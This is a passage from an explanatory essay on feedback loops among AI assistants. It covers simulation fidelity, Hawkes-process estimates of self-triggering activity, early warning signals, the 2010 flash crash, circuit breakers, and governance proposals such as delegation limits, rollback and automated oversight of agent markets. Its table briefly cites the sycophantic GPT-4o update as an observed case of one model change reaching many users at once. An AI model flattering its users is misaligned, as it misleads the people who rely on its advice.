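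*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with hundreds of people who had played the same game. In each round, players on a network chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours or exploit them. The researchers tried nine models and continued with the one closest to the human average. Cooperation among its agents fell after the early rounds and then levelled off, as it had among people. But on one of the networks, individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points among people and 7 among agents. The agents also responded differently from people to their neighbours' latest choices. Making a fifth of the agents choose at random improved the match in some respects but did not correct this difference in how they responded.

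Too little variety is a serious fault in a study of tipping points, because a cascade can depend on how widely people's thresholds vary. If language models understate the variation in thresholds as they did with these cooperation rates, a simulation could get the average threshold right and still fail to predict a cascade.

Trivial choices in a simulation's setup can also change its result. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had agents play a similar game for ten rounds and presented the same instructions as prose, a bullet list or a table. The format alone changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, while the same change moved another model's rate by 1 point. Ye and colleagues want researchers to test such choices before drawing conclusions, and most thoroughly when the conclusions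 would guide policy.

These objections mainly concern agents that stand in for people. In a study of assistants, the agents are much closer to what they represent, and researchers need to compare them with assistants in actual use. The effect of format may then be worth knowing, because two assistants that run on the same model could behave very differently if one app stores its principal's preferences as a list and the other as a paragraph.

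### The timing of events

Researchers can also work backwards from records of when things happened. In a Hawkes process, which the statistician Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971, each event temporarily makes further events more likely, as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. In a common version, the expected rate of events at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ nβe^(−β(t − tᵢ))

where μ is the background rate of events that come from outside, the sum covers all earlier events, tᵢ is the time of each one, and β is how fast its influence fades. The branching ratio, n, is the average number of further events that each event directly triggers.

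Each outside event leads to an average of n/(1 − n) later events, by the same sum as for loop gain. If n is 0.75, each outside event leads to three later ones on average, so three of every four events are triggered by earlier events. The branching ratio n is therefore also the share of events triggered by earlier ones, provided that n and μ stay constant and n is below 1. Researchers estimate n from a list of event times, using a program that finds the values of μ, n and β that make those times most probable.

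Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, applied this method to a popular futures contract on US shares. They analyzed 24 million price changes from 1998 to 2010 in windows of 10 to 30 minutes. The branching ratio was about 0.3 until mid-2000, rose to 0.6 by 2002, and was between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. They linked the increase to the growth of automated trading.

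They also compared two sudden price falls in 2010 that were similar in size and trading volume. On 27 April, when a rating agency downgraded Greece's debt, the branching ratio did not change noticeably. In the flash crash of 6 May, it rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95. Researchers would like to make the same kind of distinction between a shock and a loop for assistants, although two falls are too few to show that the method is reliable.

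Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, argued that the upward trend was an error. A 30-minute window misses whatever an event triggers later, and Filimonov and Sornette had acknowledged that their estimates were probably too low for this reason. Hardiman and colleagues assumed that each event's influence fades more slowly, and analysed two months of data at a time. Their branching ratio stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. They then generated artificial data in which the ratio was always 1 but reactions became faster over the years. The earlier method, applied to these data, wrongly gave a ratio below 1 and rising. Feedback in the real market may therefore have become faster but not stronger.

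Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, replied that long records cause the opposite error. They generated random events whose rate shifted between levels. No event triggered another, so the true branching ratio was 0, but the estimate was close to 1. Events in such data cluster in busy periods, so another event will probably follow soon after each one, and the fitted model attributes this clustering to triggering.

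News can cause the same mistake within a single day. *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (Omi, Hirata and Aihara, 2017) estimated the branching ratio for futures on Japan's Nikkei share index in three ways, which differed in how freely the background rate could change.

| Background rate in the model | Branching ratio on a quiet day | Branching ratio on a day with surprising central bank news |
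|---|---|---|
| Can change direction about every two hours | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Can change direction every 30 minutes | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Can change quickly at any time | 0.46 | 0.48 |

In the two less flexible models, traders reacting to one another accounted for much of the rush of trading on the day of the news. The flexible model's estimate over six months was 0.41.

Later work also suggests that a ratio near 1 is too high. *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality* (Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette, 2019) allowed for trends and shocks and rejected the hypothesis that n was 1 in the markets studied. *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates* (Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette, 2021) found that assuming a constant background rate can inflate the estimate by up to 0.3 in windows that span days. Sornette co-wrote both papers,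 but Omi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion separately.

A brief runaway can also be hard to recognise. Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, simulated records in which the branching ratio n was 0.65 except during a short burst at 1.35. A standard analysis, which assumes a constant n below 1, typically estimated n at 0.96, so a system that had briefly run away looked as if it were always close to doing so. In these records, 92% of events were caused by earlier events, which shows how far this share can differ from the branching ratio when n changes.

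Sornette proposes fitting two models, one with a burst of triggering and one with a burst of outside events, and keeping the one that fits the data better. In simulations where the burst came entirely from outside, the method wrongly attributed the burst to triggering less than 1% of the time. It can still fail if researchers misjudge how long an event's influence lasts. In data from South Korea's 2015 MERS outbreak, the method showed that hospital transmission had collapsed by 28 May, about two weeks before a standard measure of the reproduction number fell below 1. An analyst using the method during the outbreak would have had only a few days' lead over that measure.

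Researchers studying assistants would also want to know whether a shop's price changes trigger orders and those orders trigger price changes in turn. *Detecting Mutual Excitations in Non-Stationary Hawkes Processes* (2026) extends the theory to problems like this, where there are several sources and their background rates vary.

The timing of agents' activity can have many causes. Eziz (2026) found in *Fast Response or Silence* that most comments in Moltbook's first week received no direct reply, but that the replies that did come typically arrived within seconds. Eziz notes that the site's ranking of posts, its limits on posting or the agents' schedules could have produced this pattern. The archive doesn't record when each agent checked the site, so researchers can't use it to separate these explanations.

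### Slow recovery as a warning sign

Some methods test whether a system is becoming less stable, without identifying the loop responsible. One sign is critical slowing down, in which the system takes longer to recover from a small disturbance. The cooperative town, for example, takes about ten times as long to recover when conditions are at −0.38 as when they are at 0.

To detect it, researchers need a long series of regular measurements. They remove any trend and fit a first-order autoregressive, or AR(1), process within a window that moves along the series:

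xₜ₊₁ = φxₜ + εₜ

Here x is the distance from the normal level, φ is the fraction of that distance left after one step, and ε is a random shock with variance σ². The variance of x settles where V = φ²V + σ², which gives

V = σ²/(1 − φ²)

If σ² is 1, the variance is 1.33 when φ is 0.5 and 5.26 when φ is 0.9. A steady rise in φ or in the variance is the warning sign.

Variance and the estimate of φ can both rise when no tipping point is near. If shocks double in size while φ stays at 0.5, the variance becomes 5.33, close to what it would be at φ = 0.9 with the original shocks. More turbulent news could therefore look like an approaching tipping point. φ would not change in this case, but an estimate from 50 measurements has a typical error of about 0.12, so an apparent rise from 0.5 to 0.6 is weak evidence of a real change.

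Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings described another source of false alarms in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012). In their simulations, systems that collapsed purely by chance often showed the warning signs beforehand. Researchers who study only systems that collapsed may therefore overestimate how well the signs work.

Critical slowing down can also be absent before an abrupt change. In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* (2016), Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues examined major stock market crashes over the past century. Variance rose before the crashes, but the markets did not recover more slowly. The researchers suggest that large shocks caused the crashes while the markets were still far from a tipping point. An update to an assistant could similarly carry a whole group past a tipping point in a day, with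 no gradual approach to detect.

### Experiments that can identify a loop

An experiment can identify influence directly, because the researchers decide who is exposed to it. In the MusicLab study, published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts set up a website where 14,341 people could listen to and download 48 songs by little-known bands. They randomly assigned each visitor either to a group that saw no download counts or to one of eight parallel "worlds". Each world showed how many times its own earlier visitors had downloaded each song, with all counts starting at zero.

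Random assignment gave the worlds a similar mix of tastes, and outside events could reach all of them, so if a song's popularity differed between worlds by more than chance would allow, the visitors must have influenced one another. The differences were large. "Lockdown" ranked 26th among visitors who saw no counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. Visible counts also gave the most popular songs a larger share of downloads. Both this effect and the differences between worlds were stronger when the site listed songs by popularity. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. The main drawback of the design is that it needs many participants, because each world produces only one outcome per song, however many people it contains.

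A trial that assigns individuals rather than worlds needs far fewer people, but it assumes that people without an assistant show what would happen if nobody had one. That assumption fails when the individuals influence one another. In the earlier headphones example, recommendations also raised sales in the comparison group, so the trial understated their effect. In the job market, the same kind of trial would overstate the benefit, because applicants with assistants gain by putting the others at a disadvantage, and they lose that advantage once everyone has an assistant.

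Researchers can keep most of the influence between people within the groups they compare by randomising whole towns, as in the experiment proposed earlier for job seekers. This works less well if people often deal with other towns. It also requires many towns, because people in the same town tend to have similar results. Under the formula for the effective number of decision-makers, 20 towns of 10,000 people together provide about as much information as 400 independent people if the correlation within towns is 0.05.

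A company that releases an assistant region by region can provide a cheaper experiment by choosing the order at random. Researchers can then compare regions that have the assistant with regions still waiting for it. If the effect passes round a feedback loop, it should keep changing after the release, but it may also keep changing because people are learning to use the product. The WildChat analysis also relied on release dates, but those were not chosen at random.

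Regions that already have the assistant are a misleading comparison group for regions that have just received it. Suppose the assistant raises sales by 2 percentage points in its first month and by another 2 points every month after that. A region that has just received it will gain 2 points this month, but so will a region that received it months ago. Comparing their gains would suggest that the assistant has no effect.

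### Choosing a method, and the missing data

| Question | Method | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Could a loop exist, and who would be part of it? | Causal-loop or Agentology diagram | Knowledge of who responds to what |
| Would the loop settle or grow? | Stock-and-flow model | Measured rates and delays |
| Could differences between individuals cause a sudden jump? | Agent-based model | Individuals' decision rules and how much they vary |
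| How much activity did earlier activity trigger? | Hawkes process | Exact times of events and of outside news |
| Is the system recovering more slowly? | AR(1) process in a moving window | A long, regular series of measurements |
| Do participants' choices influence one another? | Parallel worlds or randomised groups | Control over what each group sees |
| How does a new assistant's effect build up? | Staggered release in random order | Results from each region before and after |

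Much of the data needed to measure feedback through assistants is either unrecorded or split between companies. A shop records each order but may not know whether an assistant recommended the product. The assistant's developer may have a record of the recommendation but not of the review the buyer later wrote, or of who read it. To follow an effect around a loop, researchers would need linked records of what an assistant read, what it recommended, what its principal did, and how that changed the information other people and assistants received. To calculate the spectral radius for several connected loops, they would need such records for every link.

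Researchers also rarely know which underlying model and version produced a decision, so they usually can't measure how correlated real assistants' decisions are. They rarely know how much money follows assistants' advice, so they usually can't calculate Kohli's loop gain for an actual market. And they rarely know which user behaviour developers included in the next round of training, so they usually can't confirm a retraining loop. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*, warn that regulators face a continuing "information deficit" and may not understand an AI system's effects until it is too late to intervene effectively.

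Some of these gaps could be closed without releasing private conversations. If shops published when assistants placed orders and which model version placed each one, but no customer details, researchers could begin to estimate how many of those orders were triggered by earlier ones.

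## What amplifies and what dampens: capabilities, deployment and circuit breakers

Until companies publish records like these, nobody can measure the gain of most loops that run through AI assistants, but we can often still work out whether a feature would strengthen or weaken a loop. A feature can change a loop's gain, its delay or its synchrony (how many participants act at the same moment).

A loop's speed mostly affects how long a disturbance takes to grow. With a gain of 1.1, a disturbance doubles in a little over seven rounds. People have about a week to notice it if each round takes a day, but only about seven seconds if each round takes a second. Slowing a loop down therefore does not make it safe unless somebody is watching. The two Amazon booksellers' prices changed only once a day, and the price of the book still reached $23 million.

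A loop's gain depends partly on whether assistants can act without approval. Suppose the gain would be 1.2 if assistants carried out every action they recommended. If people refuse a quarter of those actions, the gain falls to 0.9 and disturbances fade. If people get used to the requests and refuse only a tenth, the gain is 1.08 and disturbances grow. People must refuse more than one action in six to keep the gain below 1. Anthropic's measurements of its own agents suggest that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agents more often, so refusal rates alone may understate how much people intervene.

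Most features can also work in the opposite direction.

| Feature | Usual effect on a loop | When the effect can reverse | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Leaves people less time to react | Prompt corrections overshoot less | The flash crash (observed); Itkin's late fact-checker (experiment) |
| Authority to act without approval | Raises the gain and shortens the delay | The assistant follows a plan when its principal would panic | Little direct evidence |
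| Memory | Keeps an old disturbance in circulation | The assistant recognises a rumour that proved false before | Logs of delusional conversations (observed, but the cause is uncertain) |
| Persuasiveness | Raises the gain if the assistant exaggerates its principal's view | Lowers the gain if the assistant offers independent evidence | Conversations about conspiracy theories (experiments) |
| Ability to predict others | Lets a run start before anyone has acted | Lets assistants agree to hold back | The ECB's simulated fund |
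| Share of adoption | Raises the gain | Assistants that buy after a fall dampen it more as they spread | Kohli's simulated market |
| Common default settings | Raise synchrony | Similar thresholds can leave gaps that stop a cascade | Kohli's market and Granovetter's crowd (models) |
| Simultaneous updates | Change many decisions at once | A correction reaches everyone quickly | The sycophantic GPT-4o update (observed) |

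The two clearest real cases in the table, the flash crash and the GPT-4o update, did not involve assistants reacting to one another. The last two rows matter more when few companies supply the models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, puts the share of deployments that depend on three providers at over 80%. A faulty update from one of the three would therefore reach more than a quarter of all deployments on average.

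Differences in capability between assistants can also feed a feedback loop. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites early studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. People who gain from those deals can pay for an even better assistant, which gets them better deals. Tomašev and colleagues expect that assistants may come to negotiate at very high frequency, as trading programs do now. Small advantages would then have many more chances to accumulate.

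### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The official account of the flash crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators that oversee futures and shares. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues analysed individual trades in the market where the fall began. The regulators drew on an early version of this paper, so the two works are not independent.

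That market was for the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of US shares. Investors were already worried about Greek government debt, and by 2.30 pm New York time the standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2.32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken over five hours to sell. This time the program finished in 20 minutes.

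High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell quickly and hold little at any time, were probably among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then, between 2.41 and 2.44, sold about 2,000 of them. The price fell about 3% in those four minutes. The traders also traded nearly 140,000 contracts in that time, and the higher volume made the fund's program sell faster.

Many of these contracts were just changing hands among the same traders, so the high volume did not mean there were plenty of buyers. In the 14 seconds from 2.45.13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Under the 9% rule, that trading alone meant that about 2,400 more contracts had to be sold over the next minute. The price fell another 1.7% in about 15 seconds, and the standing offers to buy shrank to $58 million.

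The loop between selling and volume was therefore positive. For the loop to sustain itself, each contract the program sold would have had to lead to about 11 trades within a minute, counting the sale itself, since 0.09 × 11 ≈ 1.

At 2.45.28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused E-mini trading for five seconds. According to CME Group, which owns the exchange, the price had just dropped 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in about half a second. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but not trade. Trading then reopened with an auction, as it does at the start of each day. The price steadied and soon began to rise. According to an earlier version of the paper by Kirilenko and colleagues, it had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes and rose 6.4% in the next 23. The fund's program kept selling for the first few minutes of the recovery.

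Many individual shares were still falling. Firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares had set their systems to stop when prices moved too far. Their staff then had to judge whether the data were wrong or some catastrophe had occurred, and a significant number of firms withdrew from the market completely. Sell orders met almost no buyers. Some shares traded at a cent, and others at $100,000. Between 2.40 and 3.00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2.40 levels, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Most prices had returned to normal by 3.00.

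### What the algorithms did and did not cause

People decided to make the sale and chose a program that ignored the price. The Dow Jones index was already down about 2.5% at 2.30 and the main indices closed about 3% down, so algorithms did not cause the whole day's decline. The size of the sale alone does not explain the crash. In the previous 12 months two traders, one of them the same company, had each sold at least as many E-minis in a day without a comparable crash.

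Kirilenko and colleagues' main finding is that high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the previous three days. The 16 accounts in this group never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and the total stayed below 6,000 even with the slower market makers included. These traders could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 contracts, so the price could fall without them panicking.

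High-frequency traders usually bought as the price rose and sold as it fell, whereas market makers tended to do the opposite. The 2014 version of the paper concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. The published version, however, draws no causal conclusion from the link between their holdings and the price, because each affects the other.

The best-supported conclusion is that algorithms turned a large sale in a nervous market into a crash and spread it to other markets. The fund's program sold too fast, high-frequency trading inflated the volume that the program responded to, and traders who exploit price gaps between markets carried the fall from futures into shares. How much each contributed is still disputed. The data firm Nanex argued that the fund never sent orders designed to trade immediately, but a study that Kirilenko and colleagues cite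 found that half its orders were designed to do so. In 2015 US authorities also accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of adding to the selling pressure that day with large orders he intended to cancel, a practice called spoofing. He pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016.

The firms' automatic pauses are perhaps the most relevant part for designers of assistants. Each pause protected the firm that made it, but together they removed the buyers who would have stopped the fall. Millions of assistants that stop and ask their principals whenever a price looks strange could have the same effect.

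### When a halt speeds up the selling

A circuit breaker pauses or limits activity when a set threshold is crossed. It interrupts a loop by removing the new prices and trades that participants would react to. The reopening auction also helps because everyone who trades in it gets the same price, so being a millisecond faster is less of an advantage. Kirilenko and colleagues therefore recommended more short pauses followed by coordinated reopenings.

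The timing in 2010 supports this, but one episode cannot show whether buyers would have returned without the pause once prices were low enough. A pause also works poorly if trading can move elsewhere. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, orders went to other venues and the shares kept falling, according to CME Group, and those of the consulting firm Accenture reached one cent.

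US exchanges soon introduced circuit breakers for individual shares, which at first were triggered when a price moved 10% within five minutes, according to Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash*. Speed matters because a 10% fall over a month may reflect bad news, while the same fall in a minute is more likely to be a feedback loop. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes a later safeguard on its futures markets that also depends on how far a price moves within a set time.

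China is the hardest case for the view that circuit breakers dampen market falls. From January 2016 a fall or rise of 5% in the CSI 300 share index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5%, and within minutes of trading resuming it was down 7%. On 7 January it was down 7% about two minutes after trading resumed, and the market closed less than half an hour into the day. The authorities suspended the rule that evening. China's securities regulator said that the breaker was not the main cause of the falls but had a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before a halt, which brings the halt closer.

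Rushing to sell before a halt can be rational. Suppose an investor expects to lose 3% if a halt traps them overnight, while selling now costs 1% compared with waiting for a calmer moment. Selling is worthwhile if the chance of a halt is above one in three. Each sale lowers the price and raises that chance for everyone else. China's rule made this worse by setting the second halt, which locked investors in until the next day, only two percentage points beyond the first. By contrast, an investor caught in the E-mini's five-second pause lost almost nothing by waiting.

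Two days of trading cannot show how strong the effect was. Investors were also worried about the falling yuan and the coming end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. Prices continued to fall after the rule ended, and Shanghai's main index lost over a fifth of its value that month.

Results elsewhere are mixed. In a 2003 study of the Taiwan Stock Exchange, David Cho and colleagues found that share prices accelerated as they approached their daily upper limit, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower limit. David Abad and Roberto Pascual (2007) found no such magnet effect on the Spanish exchange, where reaching a limit led to a short auction instead of a long halt. This fits the idea that traders rush because they fear being locked in, though the two markets also differed in other ways. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen and colleagues, uses a theoretical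 model to show that a breaker can make prices more volatile and more likely to reach the threshold that triggers it.

In the US, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 halts trading for 15 minutes, and the next threshold is at 13%. The first halt was triggered on four days in March 2020, and the index did not fall 13% on any of them. The gap between thresholds is wider than it was in China, which may have helped, but many other differences between the two markets may have helped too.

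Assistants could strengthen the magnet effect, because they can calculate exactly how close prices are to a published threshold and act within seconds. An exchange could keep the threshold secret, but cautious investors might then sell even earlier.

### Spreading out responses to one signal

Spreading out responses can prevent a surge that would otherwise require a halt. Suppose 100,000 electric cars in a region are set to charge when cheap electricity begins at midnight, each drawing 7 kilowatts for three hours. If they all start together, demand jumps by 700 megawatts, and the grid operator has to add that much supply almost immediately.

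| Starts spread evenly over | Rise in demand | Peak demand |
|---|---|---|
| No time | 700 MW at once | 700 MW |
| 10 minutes | 70 MW a minute | 700 MW |
| 30 minutes | 23 MW a minute | 700 MW |
| 6 hours | 1.9 MW a minute | 350 MW |

Spreading the cars' start times over ten minutes makes demand rise much more gradually but leaves the peak as high, because the first cars are still charging when the last ones start. Spreading them lowers the peak only if the spread is longer than the time each car takes to charge. If each car takes three hours and the starts are spread evenly over six, at most half the cars are charging at once.

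Spreading requests over a short period can help much more with assistants, because their requests are brief. If 100,000 assistants contact a ticket website at the same moment and each request takes two seconds, the site has to handle 100,000 requests at once. If the requests are spread evenly over ten minutes, it has to handle only about 333 at once.

Great Britain already has a rule of this kind. The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 require new home and workplace chargers to come with default charging hours that avoid the weekday peaks, the later of which ends at 10 pm. Because that default could make thousands of cars start charging at 10 pm, the regulations also require a random delay of up to 10 minutes whenever a charger starts or changes its rate. Chargers must allow the maximum delay to be raised remotely to 30 minutes, and owners can override the delay.

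Navigation services have a similar problem, except that their advice changes the traffic they measure. In the earlier example, a road had 100 cars too many and the services sent away 250, which began a series of growing swings. If only 40% of those drivers received new advice in each round, the first correction would remove just the 100 extra cars. The services could give the advice at different times or send drivers along different routes, but some drivers would then take a slightly slower road than the best one available at that moment.

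The delay has to differ between participants. If all 250 drivers received the same advice ten minutes late, they would still leave together and would be responding to older information, which can make the swings worse.

### Proposals for assistants

Limiting how often an assistant may trade or change a price has a similar effect to slowing the assistant down. People have more time to react, but the gain falls only if the limit also prevents some of the actions. Limiting the total amount an assistant can buy or sell in an hour is usually more effective, because it stops the response from growing with the disturbance. Kohli's limit on assistants' share of daily trading, for instance, reduced losses in the simulated market.

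Limits can also apply to the number of agents. If each assistant can pass parts of a task to three others, and delegation stops after two steps, one request involves at most 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 agents. If it stops after five, the maximum is 364. Anthropic's framework for managed agents limits both how far agents can delegate and how many can run at once in a session. Safety guidance has begun to include such limits in a broader principle, multi-agent stability, which covers failures that arise from agents' interactions even if each agent passed its own tests. Under this principle, developers should set rules for how agents delegate and share information, and organisations that use the agents should test them together. Methods for such tests are still at an early stage.

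Developers can release an update to a small share of users first, but a loop may show little sign of trouble at that stage. Suppose the loop gain is proportional to the share of people who have the new version and would reach 1.2 if everyone had it.

| Share with the new version | Loop gain | Total effect of a steady unit push |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.12 | 1.14 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 0.96 | 25 |
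| 100% | 1.20 | No limit |

A developer who waited for obvious harm might stop too late, but the danger can be detected at the first stage. An effect of 1.14 at 10% release implies a gain of 0.12, and therefore a gain of 1.2 at full release. To detect this, the developer would have to measure how much the loop amplifies a disturbance, for example by comparing regions with and without the update. The calculation also assumes that the gain rises in proportion to the share of users who have the update, which may not hold if the early users are unusual.

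Rollback, which restores an earlier version or reverses an action, limits the damage from updates that go wrong. OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o in about a day, but restoring a model does not undo what people did on its advice, and a group may stay in its new state even after the old model returns (hysteresis). Some developers also want agents to group their actions so that people can reverse a whole task at once. But the prospect of reversal can cause problems. In the 2010 flash crash, firms said they stopped trading partly because they feared that exchanges would cancel one side of their trades and leave them with shares they had meant to resell.

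Human approval lowers the gain if people refuse often enough, but people cannot review thousands of actions a second. Kolt and colleagues argue that manual oversight may be ineffective at that scale and that automated oversight may become necessary despite its faults. Tomašev and colleagues propose combining automated overseers that monitor a market in real time, a second automated layer that could place temporary holds on suspicious accounts or transactions, and human experts who review the most difficult cases. This design has no test results yet. If the overseers run on the same models as the assistants, they may miss the same errors, and many simultaneous holds could remove buyers just as the firms' pauses did.

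Tomašev and colleagues' larger proposal is to partly separate markets for AI agents from the rest of the economy. They call such a market a sandbox, and it is permeable to the extent that events inside and outside can affect each other. For example, agents might trade in their own currency, which could be exchanged for ordinary money only within limits and under human oversight.

As with the three shops, weaker links between the two markets could lower their combined gain enough for disturbances to fade. If the agent market had a gain above 1 on its own, separating the markets could not prevent a runaway inside it but could reduce the harm outside it.

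Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a completely sealed market would be useless, since people want agents to buy real things. They also expect a highly permeable agent economy to emerge by default. No single company controls how permeable it is, and a company that kept its agents apart would lose business to competitors that didn't.

### Who could stop a runaway

All E-mini trading took place on one exchange, so that exchange could detect the fall and stop every trade in the contract. Assistants that shop, book and negotiate across the internet have no equivalent exchange. Tomašev and colleagues note that no single party may be able to see the whole state of such a system.

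Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations by who governs the agents. If one organisation runs them all, it can stop them itself. If several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, the platform could have the right to pause all the agents, if the members agreed to this beforehand. The open internet has no central authority, so any pause would depend on cooperation among organisations that may not know their agents are connected.

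Model providers and payment companies can't fully fill the gap, because each controls only part of a loop. If a payment company noticed the coffee price war and blocked assistants' orders at both shops, each shop's pricing software would detect a loss of sales and respond by cutting the price. The pause would work only if it included the pricing software too. A model provider could stop every assistant that runs on its model, but this would itself be a common shock, leaving travel bookings half made and bills unpaid.

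Organisations that each see only part of the system could still agree on a common warning signal. For instance, a marketplace that detected unusually fast price changes could warn the others, and each could then slow its own systems by a different amount. The organisations would have to agree in advance on who may send the warning and who pays if it is false, because they would have no time to negotiate during a runaway.

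They would also have to act on limited evidence, because by the time the evidence is clear, too many agents may be affected for a pause to contain the spread. Kolt and colleagues compare early intervention to closing borders in a pandemic, which is most useful before the disease has spread, when no one yet knows how serious it is.

### What friction costs

Acting early causes more false alarms. If a system watches 10,000 markets and each produces a false alarm once in 1,000 days, it will wrongly pause ten markets a day on average. People may then learn to ignore the alarms or move their business to places without them.

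Safeguards also burden users when nothing goes wrong. Someone who takes 15 seconds to approve each of an assistant's 40 daily actions spends ten minutes a day on it, which may be most of the time the assistant saved. A random delay is less of a burden. If it costs each of a million users a penny a day, the total is about £3.7 million a year, which is worthwhile if the delay prevents a £100 million loss at least once every 27 years. It is hard to estimate how often such losses would occur, because nobody has observed a runaway among assistants on that scale.

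Delays can also block useful responses. In a shortage, a quick rise in price attracts new supply and discourages waste, and a rule that slows every price change slows this negative feedback too. It is therefore better to apply friction where there is evidence of positive feedback and to exempt actions that reduce a disturbance. A market might limit sales during a sudden fall in prices but let people buy freely, although traders could respond by selling before the limit took effect.

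Finally, the people who accept the friction may not be the ones who benefit. If two people are bidding for a flat and only one has an assistant that waits for a random delay of up to ten minutes, that person will lose the flat. Few people would therefore choose the slower assistant, even if everyone would be better off with a delay. Great Britain's rule avoids part of this problem by applying to every new home and workplace charger, whatever the manufacturer. A similar rule for assistants would be harder to enforce, because users can switch to an assistant in another country much more easily than households can replace their chargers.
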